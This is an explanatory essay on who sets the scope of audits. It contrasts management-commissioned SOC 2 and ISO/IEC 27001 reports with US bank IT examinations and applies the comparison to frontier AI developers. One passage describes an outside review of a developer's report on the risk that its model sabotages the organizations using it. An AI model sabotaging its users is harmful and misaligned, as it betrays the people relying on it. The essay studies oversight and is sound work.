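# Examinations scoped by an outside supervisor, compared with audits commissioned by management, and their use for frontier AI developers

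## Who decides what an audit looks at

In an audit, a qualified person checks an organization's records, systems or conduct against a standard so that people outside the organization can rely on the result. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, customers on audits of a supplier's data security, and the public on government inspections of banks and power plants. No auditor looks at everything, so someone decides beforehand which systems, people, time periods and questions the audit will cover. That decision may be made by the organization under examination or by a public authority with a legal right to enter and inspect it.

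Who decides what an audit covers now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside audits of these companies. It notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

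### Scope, criteria and attestation

The scope of an audit is the set of systems, people, dates and questions it covers. *Audit scope*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), follows the international standards body ISO in defining it as the "extent and boundaries of an audit", which auditors generally describe by listing locations, organizational units, activities and processes.

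Criteria, which are separate from scope, are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge what turns up within that scope. CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements* gives a similar definition. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow criteria to come from laws, published standards and the organization's own policies. Scope and criteria are easy to confuse because a weakness in either produces the same reassuring report. A company can pass even a rigorous audit if the auditor applies the company's own lenient policy or examines only one office where little happens.

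An attestation is a report in which an independent practitioner gives an opinion on some subject, measured against stated criteria. The subject is often a statement by the company's management, which accountants call an assertion. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Definitions of Terms* defines an assertion as any declaration about whether the subject matter is in accordance with the criteria. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard from the US regulator of audit firms, allows the subject to take many forms. CAMICO's list separates the engaging party, who hires the practitioner, from the responsible party, who is accountable for the subject, but one company can be both.

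In a management-commissioned attestation, the company picks the assessor, pays the fee and sets the scope. Familiar examples are the SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates that software companies show to customers. When no law prescribes the check, the company has a good deal of freedom. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, wrote in a comment letter to the regulator that where no contract, law or regulation requires a specific engagement, the engaging party and the needs of the report's intended users generally influence which type of engagement takes place (CAQ, 2022). Users therefore have some influence, and a large customer can insist on a wider report, but they have to know what to ask for.

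In a supervisor-scoped examination, an outside authority with a legal right of access decides the subject, depth, timing and samples. The supervisor is a public authority, or a body under one, that orders the examination and can act on the results; the examiner carries it out. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to respond to it. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at a new product before it reaches the market, without first opening an investigation. Wills concedes that supervisors may grow deferential to the industry they oversee or use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers.

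A "third-party audit" is conducted by someone outside the organization and its business partners, but the term doesn't specify who decided what the audit would cover. ISO's table of audit types, for example, puts both certification audits and statutory or regulatory audits in the third-party column.

### A clean opinion beside a large fraud

From 2011 to 2015 the accounting firm KPMG audited Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, and concluded each year that the bank maintained effective internal control over financial reporting. During those years, employees under pressure to meet sales goals were opening accounts in customers' names without asking them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes a practice that involved thousands of employees and millions of accounts or products. Some employees forged signatures, and some changed customers' contact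 details so that the customers would not find out.

KPMG knew about some of this. In a letter to four US senators, Doughtie (2016), then KPMG's chairman and chief executive, explained why the firm stood by all five of its opinions. Moving a customer's money from one authorized account into several unauthorized ones does not change the bank's total deposits, and only the total appears in the financial statements. An outside consultant put the fees from unauthorized accounts at under $5 million over five years, while the bank's net income in 2015 alone was about $23 billion. None of the employees involved worked in financial reporting or could influence it. KPMG concluded that no key control over financial reporting had failed.

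The senators were not satisfied, and Senator Warren's office (2017) objected that KPMG had known of the problems and still issued five consecutive years of clean reports. KPMG may have judged too narrowly which controls counted as "key". But even if Doughtie was right on every point, the opinions were about whether the accounts were accurate, not whether bank employees were defrauding customers, so an honest auditor could have signed them.

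Wells Fargo did not set this limit itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, requires such audits of public companies (CNN, 2016), so a narrow scope is not always a management trick. Outside supervisors can also look in the wrong place. Banking regulators oversaw Wells Fargo throughout, and KPMG's auditors interviewed those regulators, but the fraud continued until 2016.

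### Eight questions about any regime

"Was the audit independent?" is too coarse a question for cases like this. It breaks up into at least eight:

1. Who sets the scope? It may be management, a legislature or a supervisor. It also matters who can widen the scope halfway through, when something odd turns up.
2. Who picks the examiner? A company that chooses its own can shop around for a gentle one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement.
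3. Who pays? A fee that the company negotiates gives the examiner a reason to want next year's contract. A compulsory levy does so much less.
4. What access is guaranteed? A company can decline to renew access that it granted by contract. It can't do that with access that a statute grants.
5. Who selects the samples? The population is the complete set of records or events that an examiner could test, and the sample is the part that the examiner does test. A fair sample from an incomplete population is still misleading.
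6. Who receives the findings? A report that stops with the executives who ordered it has a different effect from one that goes to the board, a regulator or the public.
7. What follows from them? The answer can be anything from a polite letter to the loss of a license.
8. Who checks the examiner? For KPMG, the answer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

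The party that sets an audit's scope is not always the one that commissions it. For the Wells Fargo audits, Congress set the subject and a regulator watched the auditor, but the bank remained the auditor's client. In June 2012 TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, carried out a social audit (a check on working conditions) on one floor of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed textile factories. The building collapsed in April 2013, and about 1,100 people died. The factory had not commissioned the audit. The client was a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme through which retailers and importers check their suppliers. Having an outside client did not widen the scope. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that a German government contact point for complaints about multinational companies found that the audit had not covered the building's structure.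 ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, from a human rights group that criticizes the auditor, asks why the audit report then described the construction quality as good. That is a reasonable question. Readers draw conclusions about matters outside an audit's scope, and auditors sometimes comment on them.

An outside reviewer can reach its own conclusions about an AI developer's report while the developer decides what the report covers. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model poses a very low risk of sabotaging the organizations that use it. METR (2026), an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report using an unredacted copy and other material that Anthropic shared, and published its own conclusions. But Anthropic had already limited the report to harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, excluding cases where intentional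 harmful actions by humans play a central role. A reviewer could therefore agree with the whole report without considering what an executive might do with the model.

A company can also change who decides one part of an audit and leave the other parts as they were. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its own governance structure, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewer. This at least partly changes who picks the reviewer, but the company still writes the reports under review.

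### When the people to be checked run the company

Most internal controls protect a company from its junior staff. Protecting a frontier AI developer from its senior leaders is harder, because they have the most power over both its strongest models and its audits.

Outsiders often cannot test the models in question. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use their most capable systems in-house for weeks or months before any release, and that insiders may have versions without the safety filters applied to public users. Some models are never released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were making heavy use of a model it had no plans to release.

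Delaney and colleagues write that an insider could use such a system to corrupt the training of later models, mount large cyberattacks, or work on biological weapons, or could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and take them elsewhere. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) goes further and warns that a small group of conspirators could use the resulting concentration of power to overthrow an elected government. This forecast relies on estimates that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030, while the more modest abuses that Delaney and colleagues list don't depend on that assumption.

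Developers recognize the problem, at least in their published documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers have controls that restrict employees "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged technical staff. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does plan to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for, among other things, worrying behavior by insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's admission, in its February 2026 risk report, that "sophisticated insiders" remained out of scope for the security standard it was then applying.

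Two kinds of access make senior insiders difficult to check. Privileged access means rights to change systems, permissions or logs that ordinary users cannot change. Every company needs a few people with these rights to repair servers and create accounts. Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the normal approval, so that an engineer can respond to an outage at once. A colleague is supposed to review its use afterwards. Both kinds of access are legitimate, but an administrator with enough rights may be able to edit the record of what he did, and the colleague who reviews an emergency login may report to the person who made it.

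Suppose an auditor asks for a list of every break-glass (emergency access) login in a quarter and tests twenty of them. If an administrator has deleted one login from the list, all twenty can still pass, however carefully the auditor chose them. To catch the deletion, the auditor needs a second record that the administrator does not control, and the right to demand it.

A chief executive with no technical privileges can still get round controls that bind everyone else, sometimes simply by telling an administrator to make an exception. This use of senior authority is called management override. Executives can also influence the audit itself without bribing or deceiving anyone. They can leave executive accounts out of scope, for which there are respectable reasons such as cost and confidentiality, and the auditor then reports truthfully on the rest.

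Leaders can also shape the evidence auditors see. The Justice Department found that the top managers of Wells Fargo's retail business knew of the misconduct as early as 2002 and played it down to the board, blaming individual employees when the cause was the sales model. KPMG's evidence included reports that went to a committee of that board. Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Auditors rely more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged the top two of their four levels not yet feasible. A check on executives would need something close to the top level, since executives are in a position to deceive the auditor.

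Independent directors could commission the audit instead of the chief executive. Wells Fargo's independent directors ordered their own investigation, which was still under way in November 2016, about fourteen years after the managers in question first knew of the problem.

### Three US regimes with an outside supervisor

Federal and state banking agencies examine the information technology of the banks they supervise, including how managers run it. They can also examine outside firms that provide technology services to banks.

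The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses and inspects commercial nuclear reactors. The companies that operate the plants are primarily responsible for safety, and the NRC can fine them or order a reactor to shut down.

The PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspects the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Its inspectors judge the auditor's work, not the client's business.

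## Reading the scope of a report that management commissioned

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates both rely on an outside professional who works within a boundary that the company has set. The professional can object if the boundary is misleading, but can't make the company give access to a system it has left out.

### How a company sets the scope of a SOC 2 report

Certified public accountants write the family of System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the reports help users assess the risks of outsourcing. The typical reader of a SOC 2 report has handed data to a supplier and wants to know whether the supplier is looking after it. A SOC 2 report covers one system. A separate AICPA product, the cybersecurity examination, usually covers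 a whole organization, as Blanco-Best explained in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022).

Companies often show the full report only to customers who ask for it, but METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, has posted its own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform where METR tests AI models. The auditor was Insight Assurance, a firm in Tampa, Florida.

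METR's management set most of the report's scope. It wrote the description of the system and is responsible for its completeness. It also selected the criteria, identified the risks and listed the controls meant to address them. Management then signed an assertion that the description met AICPA's requirements and that the controls were suitably designed. Insight Assurance's opinion covers the same two points.

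The criteria come from AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* explains that security is always included and management chooses whether to add any of the others. METR chose only security. Its report uses the 2017 criteria with guidance that AICPA revised in 2022. An earlier printing of AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) notes that criteria from a body AICPA has designated are suitable by definition, so the auditor doesn't have to defend the choice of criteria.

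These criteria are broad enough that two companies can both receive clean reports while having quite different levels of protection. One criterion requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, taking into account "least privilege" (giving each person only the access the job needs) and the separation of duties. METR lists four controls under it: a quarterly review of who has access, an access policy, a checklist for departing staff, and access based on job role. Another company could meet the same criterion with stricter or looser controls, provided its auditor found them suitable.

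A Type 1 report, like METR's, covers the design of the controls on a single day, in this case August 1, 2025. The auditor's opinion is that the controls would do their job if they operated effectively. A Type 2 report includes tests of whether the controls did operate over a period, so only a Type 2 report could show that someone skipped an access review in March. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) from OneTrust, a company that sells privacy software, covers October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025.

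METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which the report classes as a "subservice organization". Under the inclusive method, an examiner also examines such a supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier to cooperate. Under the carve-out method, the examiner leaves those controls out and assumes that they work. METR's report carves AWS out, so Insight Assurance did not evaluate how AWS protects its data centers or destroys old equipment. METR's management reads AWS's own SOC 2 report once a year, or delegates the job. A customer worried about disk theft would have to read the AWS report too, which has its own scope.

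### What the accountant can challenge

Two AICPA standards govern an examination based on management's assertion. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the accountant applies them together: AT-C section 105 covers every attestation, and AT-C section 205 adds the rules for this type of examination. Both are in the February edition of the standards in force (AICPA, 2026).

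An accountant can first object before taking the job. Under AICPA's guide to SOC 2 work, whose table of contents World of Books reproduces, the accountant determines whether the subject is appropriate and whether management is likely to have a reasonable basis for its assertion. The accountant also assesses whether the company's main promises to its customers, as the description states them, are appropriate. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work, explains in *SOC 2 Scope* that management defines the scope and must disclose it clearly and fairly, while the auditor evaluates whether it is appropriate and accurately presented. A company may include only some of its services, though Sensiba warns against cherry-picking.

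Management chooses the system to be examined, but the accountant has much more authority over how thoroughly to examine it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that any arrangement limiting an accountant's ability to "set scope and timing", obtain evidence or report deficiencies can threaten independence. The warning is about contracts with vendors of compliance software, and "scope" there most likely means the extent of the accountant's own testing, so it probably doesn't contradict Sensiba.

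An accountant who finds the boundary misleading can qualify the opinion, turn the work down or ask management to redraw the boundary. These are serious threats to a company that needs a clean report to close a sale, but none of them gives the accountant access to the system that management left out.

The rules on fraud are also poorly suited to checking executives. CPA Academy's summary of section 205 says the accountant should report known or suspected fraud to the responsible party, which in a SOC 2 examination is the company, acting through its management. An accountant who suspects the chief executive may be able to go to the board instead, but the information normally still stays inside the company.

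The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has proposed stricter requirements for assessing risk, including the risk of fraud, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). An accountant carrying out an examination would also have to obtain evidence that the information used is accurate and complete, which is directly relevant when an administrator deletes one login from a list. The changes would not give the accountant control over which system the company submits. If the board adopts them, they will apply to work that begins on or after June 15, 2029.

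Dropping management's assertion would not settle who chooses the scope. AICPA (2020) created a "direct examination", in which the accountant measures the subject against the criteria and needs no written assertion from management, but someone still has to hire the accountant and agree on the subject.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 scope works

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the policies, risk assessments and controls through which an organization protects information. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cite the 2022 edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). A certification body issues a certificate to a company that meets the standard. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) notes that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The difference matters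 to a reader because a SOC 2 report includes a long description of the system, while a certificate may give its scope in a sentence or two.

The company writes the scope statement. Under clause 4.3, which Cloud Security Alliance quotes, the organization "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of its management system. The company has to consider its circumstances, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and where its activities depend on those of other organizations. It doesn't have to include every system it owns, and a valid scope can be one product or one office.

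The company next assesses the risks within its scope, decides which controls it needs, and records them with its reasons in a Statement of Applicability. ISACA's *Making the SoA an Information Security Governance Tool* explains this document under the 2013 edition of the standard, which grouped its reference controls under 14 headings. The 2022 edition has 93 controls in four groups. The controls are listed in an annex, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. A company can therefore narrow a certificate either by putting a system outside the scope or by keeping it in and arguing that a particular control doesn't apply to it. The second kind of omission appears only in the Statement of Applicability, which customers don't always get to see.

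Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for certifiers. A first audit has two stages, one mainly on documents and readiness and one on what the company does in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes surveillance visits at least once a calendar year, each covering part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. On every visit the certifier's staff, not the company, choose which records to pull and whom to interview. But they choose only from within the scope the company wrote, so they can return every year without entering a building that the scope leaves out.

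### Six things to look for

A reader with the full report can find most of what matters in about an hour. The items below start with the easiest to find.

1. Find the system boundary, in the system description of a SOC 2 report or the scope line of an ISO certificate. METR's covers its production platform, along with the tools that deploy software and store passwords for it. Developer sandboxes (areas for trying out code) and non-production accounts are out, and so is anything that supports the service only indirectly.

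2. List the excluded entities. These include carved-out suppliers such as AWS, and may also include subsidiaries, foreign offices or a recently acquired company. A familiar company name on the cover doesn't mean that the whole company is inside.

3. Check the period. Insight Assurance signed METR's report four and a half months after the date it covers, and by then METR had changed the main internal service it was using and developing. With Type 2 reports, look for a gap between one period and the next. Companies often cover the months since the last report with a "bridge letter", which is management's own statement and carries no auditor's opinion.

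4. Read the exceptions. In a Type 2 report the auditor lists the tests and any cases in which a control failed. An auditor can give a clean opinion despite several exceptions after judging that they weren't serious enough to change it, and the reader may disagree. METR's report has no exceptions because a Type 1 examination doesn't test operation over time.

5. Find the controls left to others. Some reports assume that customers will do their part, for instance by removing their own former employees' accounts. Fragment's *2025 SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), from a software company, relies on controls of this kind, which its auditor did not examine. METR's report requires none from its users.

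6. Ask whether executives' accounts were in the tested population. METR restricts administrative access to "authorized personnel" and reviews access quarterly, but the access controls don't single out its leaders. A reader can't tell from them who reviews the chief executive's access. In a Type 2 report, the useful follow-up questions are which list the auditor sampled from, who produced it, and whether it included executives, emergency accounts and the master account at the cloud provider.

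The answer to the last question is often not in the report. An auditor can test access thoroughly by drawing a fair sample of all users, but in a company of two thousand people, that sample will probably miss the five people who run the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which was updated on July 28, lists eight enterprise products and marks which of them fall within the company's SOC 2 Type 2 report and two ISO certifications. Six are marked for all three, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex, and the API Platform, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. The table lists products, so the absence of training clusters and unreleased models is expected and doesn't prove that the auditor saw nothing of them. For example, research staff and customer products may share a login system, and controls over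 shared parts could be in scope. The report's system description would show whether they are.

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The previous one covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. The latest report includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Readers need an account to see the report. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is public, and the portal also lists a Statement of Applicability. The portal's announcement of the certificate names only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but the July table also lists Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare as covered. A careful customer would check the current certificate rather than the announcement.

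Anthropic publishes less detail. For its commercial products, it lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It invites readers to request the documents and covers its consumer products on a separate page. Carahsoft, which resells Claude to government agencies, states in its brochure *TX-RAMP Level 2 Certification* (2026) that processing for Anthropic's API takes place in a SOC 2-assessed "production environment". If that phrase means the same as it does in METR's report, development systems are outside the audit's scope, but a reseller's brochure is weak evidence of that scope.

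Both developers' public pages partly describe the audit boundary, and OpenAI's also give the period covered. Readers need the full reports to see the exceptions and the controls left to customers. Neither company's public list of credentials shows whether an auditor has ever tested an executive's account.

### A report that stops short of the research cluster

Suppose a developer called Northfield AI sells an assistant to hospitals and banks. Its Type 2 report covers "the production environment for the Northfield assistant and API" over twelve months. The report does not cover Northfield's internal research cluster, the computers on which the company trains new models.

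| | Customer service | Research cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Customers' data and copies of released models | Unreleased models and the original weights of released ones |
| Administrators | 30 | 12, including the chief technology officer |
| Auditor's access tests | 15 administrators and 2 of the 4 quarterly reviews | None |
| Exceptions | One former employee's account stayed open three days too long | Unknown |

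The hospital's security team works through the six steps and is satisfied, with good reason. The auditor tested the system that holds patients' data, chose the accounts independently and reported a small lapse. The team even asks about executives, and Northfield truthfully replies that none has administrator rights in the production environment. The chief technology officer gave them up two years ago, which was good practice.

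That officer can still copy an unreleased model's weights from the research cluster and then edit the log. Every sentence in the report would still be true if this happened. The same applies to a released model, because the auditor examined access to the copy that serves customers, not to the original on the cluster.

Whether the auditor could have insisted on a wider boundary depends on what Northfield promised. If the description claimed that Northfield protects "its models", leaving out the place where most of them are stored would mislead readers, and the auditor should object. If Northfield trains new models on customers' conversations, patients' data moves into the cluster, and the boundary should include it. But if the promises concern only customers' data, and that data never leaves the production environment, the auditor has little ground to object. The result is much the same under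 ISO/IEC 27001. Northfield would have to consider the service's dependence on models from the cluster when setting its scope, but it could still certify the service alone.

Northfield could commission a second SOC 2 report on the cluster, or a cybersecurity examination of the whole company. Either would be an improvement, because the auditor would apply the criterion on least privilege to the twelve administrators and might well ask why a senior executive needs to be one of them. But management would still write the description and the list of controls, and the chief technology officer would probably be among the people approving them.

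### The case for commissioned reports

These reports still have some value. Because SOC 2 auditors share a set of criteria, a bank choosing between two suppliers can compare their reports, at least category by category. The tests are also repeatable. An accountant uses records to check whether somebody carried out the June access review, for example, and a second accountant with the same records should get the same answer. The accountant aims for reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of financial statements.

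Accountants can also be sued or lose their license for negligent work, and AICPA can act against its members and refer cases to state regulators. Other accountants also inspect a selection of each firm's work, in a process called peer review. *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), by the accounting firm Plante Moran, points readers to an AICPA database that lists auditors' peer review status, which is worth checking and takes only a few minutes.

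Cost is another advantage. One report can serve hundreds of customers who would otherwise each send their own inspectors, and METR got one with a staff of about thirty. But in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (2026), accountants warn that vendors offering quicker and cheaper reports are putting the whole service at risk. AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It has also told peer reviewers to watch for firms whose reports, risk assessments and sample sizes are identical from one client to the next, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). When reviewers see warning signs, they may compare several files, often about five. Changing who pays auditors, which researchers have tested in experiments, might make them more careful inside the boundary.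 Better peer review would too, but it wouldn't extend the boundary to include Northfield's research cluster.

Defenders of commissioned reports reasonably answer complaints about scope by saying that the report states its boundary and that a customer who wants more can ask. Cloud Security Alliance's *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained* notes that companies typically add optional categories, at extra cost, when they have a business need or a customer requires them. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for early 2025 covered four products, and the July 2026 table lists at least six in scope. Customer pressure may explain part of that growth, though OpenAI has also launched new products since the earlier report.

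The reply is convincing where customers are protecting their own data, because they know what they handed over and can take their business elsewhere. It is much weaker for the research cluster. A hospital has little reason to pay for an examination of models it will never use, and the people whom a stolen model might harm may not be customers. Anyone can download METR's report, but it is formally restricted to METR, its users and partners, their auditors, and regulators who understand such reports. A member of the public has no contract through which to ask for a report with a wider scope.

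Even a very large customer would be asking executives to commission a test of their own access, and the executives can refuse unless a law on AI audits requires the test. If they agree, the customer should make sure the contract names the research cluster, lists the executives' accounts as a separate group that the auditor tests in full, and requires a login record from a system that Northfield's administrators can't edit.

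## How a bank IT examination is scoped and run

Federal examiners decide which of a US bank's systems to look at, and the law obliges the bank to let them in. Northfield's executives, by contrast, could refuse to let an auditor into the research cluster.

### The power to examine

Three federal agencies supervise most US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks.

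Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, gives the OCC its power to examine banks. Its examiners can look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question officers under oath, as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. The section descends from an act of 1864 and doesn't mention computers, but its wording gives a bank no basis for excluding any system from an examination. Banks pay for the examiners through assessments that the Comptroller sets, so they can't negotiate the fee or choose a different examiner. If a bank has not acted on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller can publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice.

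A separate statute requires the FDIC to carry out a full on-site examination of each bank it supervises at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for certain small banks. The FDIC supervised 2,700 institutions in March 2026.

Banks rent much of their technology, and the Bank Service Company Act lets the three federal banking agencies examine the services that suppliers perform for them. METR's auditor assumed that Amazon's controls worked, whereas a bank supervisor can check a supplier's controls itself. According to the FDIC's *2025 Report on Cybersecurity and Resilience*, the agencies examine suppliers jointly and make the reports available to the banks that use them. In 2024 the FDIC also reviewed how well several major suppliers controlled their privileged accounts, a subject it could choose without waiting for a supplier to propose it.

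### One examination from start to finish

The FDIC runs its IT examinations under the Information Technology Risk Examination program (InTREx), which it launched in 2016 with the Federal Reserve and state regulators. The OCC uses its own procedures. In 2024 the FDIC carried out 1,205 IT examinations of banks and suppliers. The fullest public account of how these examinations work is *Implementation of the FDIC’s Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Program* (2023), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog.

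An examination begins with a questionnaire. When the program started, banks completed it 90 days ahead, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The FDIC's *Information Technology Profile (ITP)* has 13 questions, cut from 26 in 2019. The bank reports which systems it runs itself, whether it writes its own software, whether anyone has attacked it since the last examination, whether key IT managers have changed, and who can reach the network remotely, including employees or board members using their own devices. An executive officer attests that the answers are accurate. The FDIC uses them to place the bank at one of three levels of complexity, which determines how much IT training the lead examiner needs.

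The IT examiner in charge sends the bank a list of documents to produce, then uses them to write the scope, which sets out a strategy and the areas of highest risk. If a bank writes no software, for instance, the team may skip the procedures on source code. A bank that provides technology to other banks will probably be examined more closely. The bank supplies much of the information behind the scope but does not decide what it covers, and the examiners can widen their work partway through if they find something worrying.

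The work itself follows four modules:

- Audit deals with the bank's own IT auditors, including their independence and whether they report serious problems to the board in time.
- Management deals with how the board and executives plan, staff and oversee technology.
- Development and Acquisition deals with how the bank buys, builds and installs systems.
- Support and Delivery deals with daily operations, including security and recovery from failures.

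Each module is a list of procedures. Examiners must complete every procedure but can decide how deeply to go. In the Audit module, for example, they check whether the IT auditor reports directly to the board or its audit committee and has no conflicting duties. As an optional control test, they can check the organization chart, the auditor's job description and the committee's minutes. In the Management module, they check whether employees' access to systems and confidential data allows for separation of duties. A bank would probably have trouble passing that check if its database administrators could edit the log of their own actions.

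The examiners write a comment on each procedure and use the comments to grade several broader statements called decision factors. In the Audit module, one of these is the adequacy of IT coverage in the bank's audit plan. The grades inform the examiners' rating of the module under the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT), which runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The lead examiner then gives the bank a composite rating on the same scale. Both ratings rely on the examiners' judgment rather than a formula. The composite rating influences the bank's general Management rating, so it can affect the bank's deposit insurance premiums.

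The bank's management receives a written report with the ratings, the reasons for them and any corrections management has promised. The most important findings are matters requiring attention (MRAs), which the bank must correct. The FDIC, which used to call them Matters Requiring Board Attention, tracks them in a database, and the next team of examiners must read the previous report when planning its work. If a problem is more serious, or the bank doesn't fix it, the agency can take enforcement action, such as ordering the bank to stop a practice.

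The FDIC last announced changes to these procedures in September 2023. Its *Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Procedures* (2023) reorganized the Audit module and added clearer instructions for checking that banks report serious computer incidents within the required 36 hours. URSIT also remains in use. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (June 2026) lists it as the system for rating both banks and their suppliers.

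The same bank can get a lighter examination from one supervisor than from another. The FDIC alternates examinations with state agencies, and in a 2022 survey 14 of 40 state agencies used a shortened version of InTREx at least some of the time. For simple banks, the Federal Reserve uses a version with fewer than half the procedures. Its officials told the inspector general's auditors that they lacked the staff and time for the full version.

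### How much examiners take on trust

Examiners have the legal power to see everything, but they still rely heavily on what the bank provides. The bank fills in the questionnaire, supplies the documents, and has its employees answer questions. Examiners also observe operations directly and may choose to run control tests. They can also rely on tests that the bank's internal or external auditors have already done, so part of a supervisor-scoped examination may consist of reading a report that management commissioned.

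In the Audit module, the examiner checks whether those auditors are reliable, which makes relying on them less circular. Unlike a hospital reading Northfield's SOC 2 report, the examiner can sample the auditors' working papers, see what they left out and compare their conclusions with what later went wrong at the bank.

SOC reports mostly come into an examination through the bank's suppliers. A bank that rents its main systems has to monitor the company providing them, and banks commonly use the supplier's SOC report to do this. Examiners can ask whether anyone at the bank read the report and followed up on its exceptions. The agencies also examine some suppliers themselves, which provides an official report to compare with the SOC report. The 2023 update gave examiners more specific instructions for using these official reports.

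Relying on the bank for evidence is most dangerous when the person under suspicion controls that evidence. A falsified list of emergency logins would mislead a bank examiner as easily as a hired auditor. The examiner has the right to demand a second record from another system. But examiners decide whether to test a control based on how risky the area looks, and an area may look safe because someone has altered the records.

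### Year-round supervision at the largest banks

A small bank may go more than a year between examinations, while the largest banks are supervised continuously by teams that stay assigned to one institution and carry out targeted reviews through the year. A standing team can return to a finding after a month, and is more likely to notice that a key manager has left or that the minutes have become vague. Familiarity may also make the team more deferential to the bank, a danger Wills concedes.

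The FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve also compare large banks with one another. They jointly run cybersecurity reviews across the eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. In reviews of this kind, which supervisors call horizontal, examiners ask several companies the same questions at once. This makes it easier to see when one bank's practice is unusually weak, even if its managers insist that it is standard.

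IT examinations require experienced examiners, and the FDIC is short of them. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026) reports that the division overseeing the most complex banks lost more than 20% of its staff in 2025, and that the agency planned to shrink its Continuous Examination Program in 2026. The FDIC OIG also calculated that 31% of the examiners with advanced IT credentials could retire in 2022 and that 64% would be able to by 2027.

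### Why the findings stay confidential

An examination report is confidential supervisory information. It belongs to the agency, and the bank generally can't show it to outsiders without permission. A bank isn't allowed to advertise a good URSIT rating the way a software company can share a good SOC 2 report with customers.

Secrecy makes bankers more likely to speak openly, because their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It also keeps from the public poor ratings, which could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and lists of unpatched systems, which would be useful to attackers. But it means that depositors and investors can't tell whether a bank has ignored its examiners, or whether the examiners were any good. The exceptions are that client banks can see reports on their suppliers, formal enforcement orders are usually public, and the Comptroller has the power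 of publication described above.

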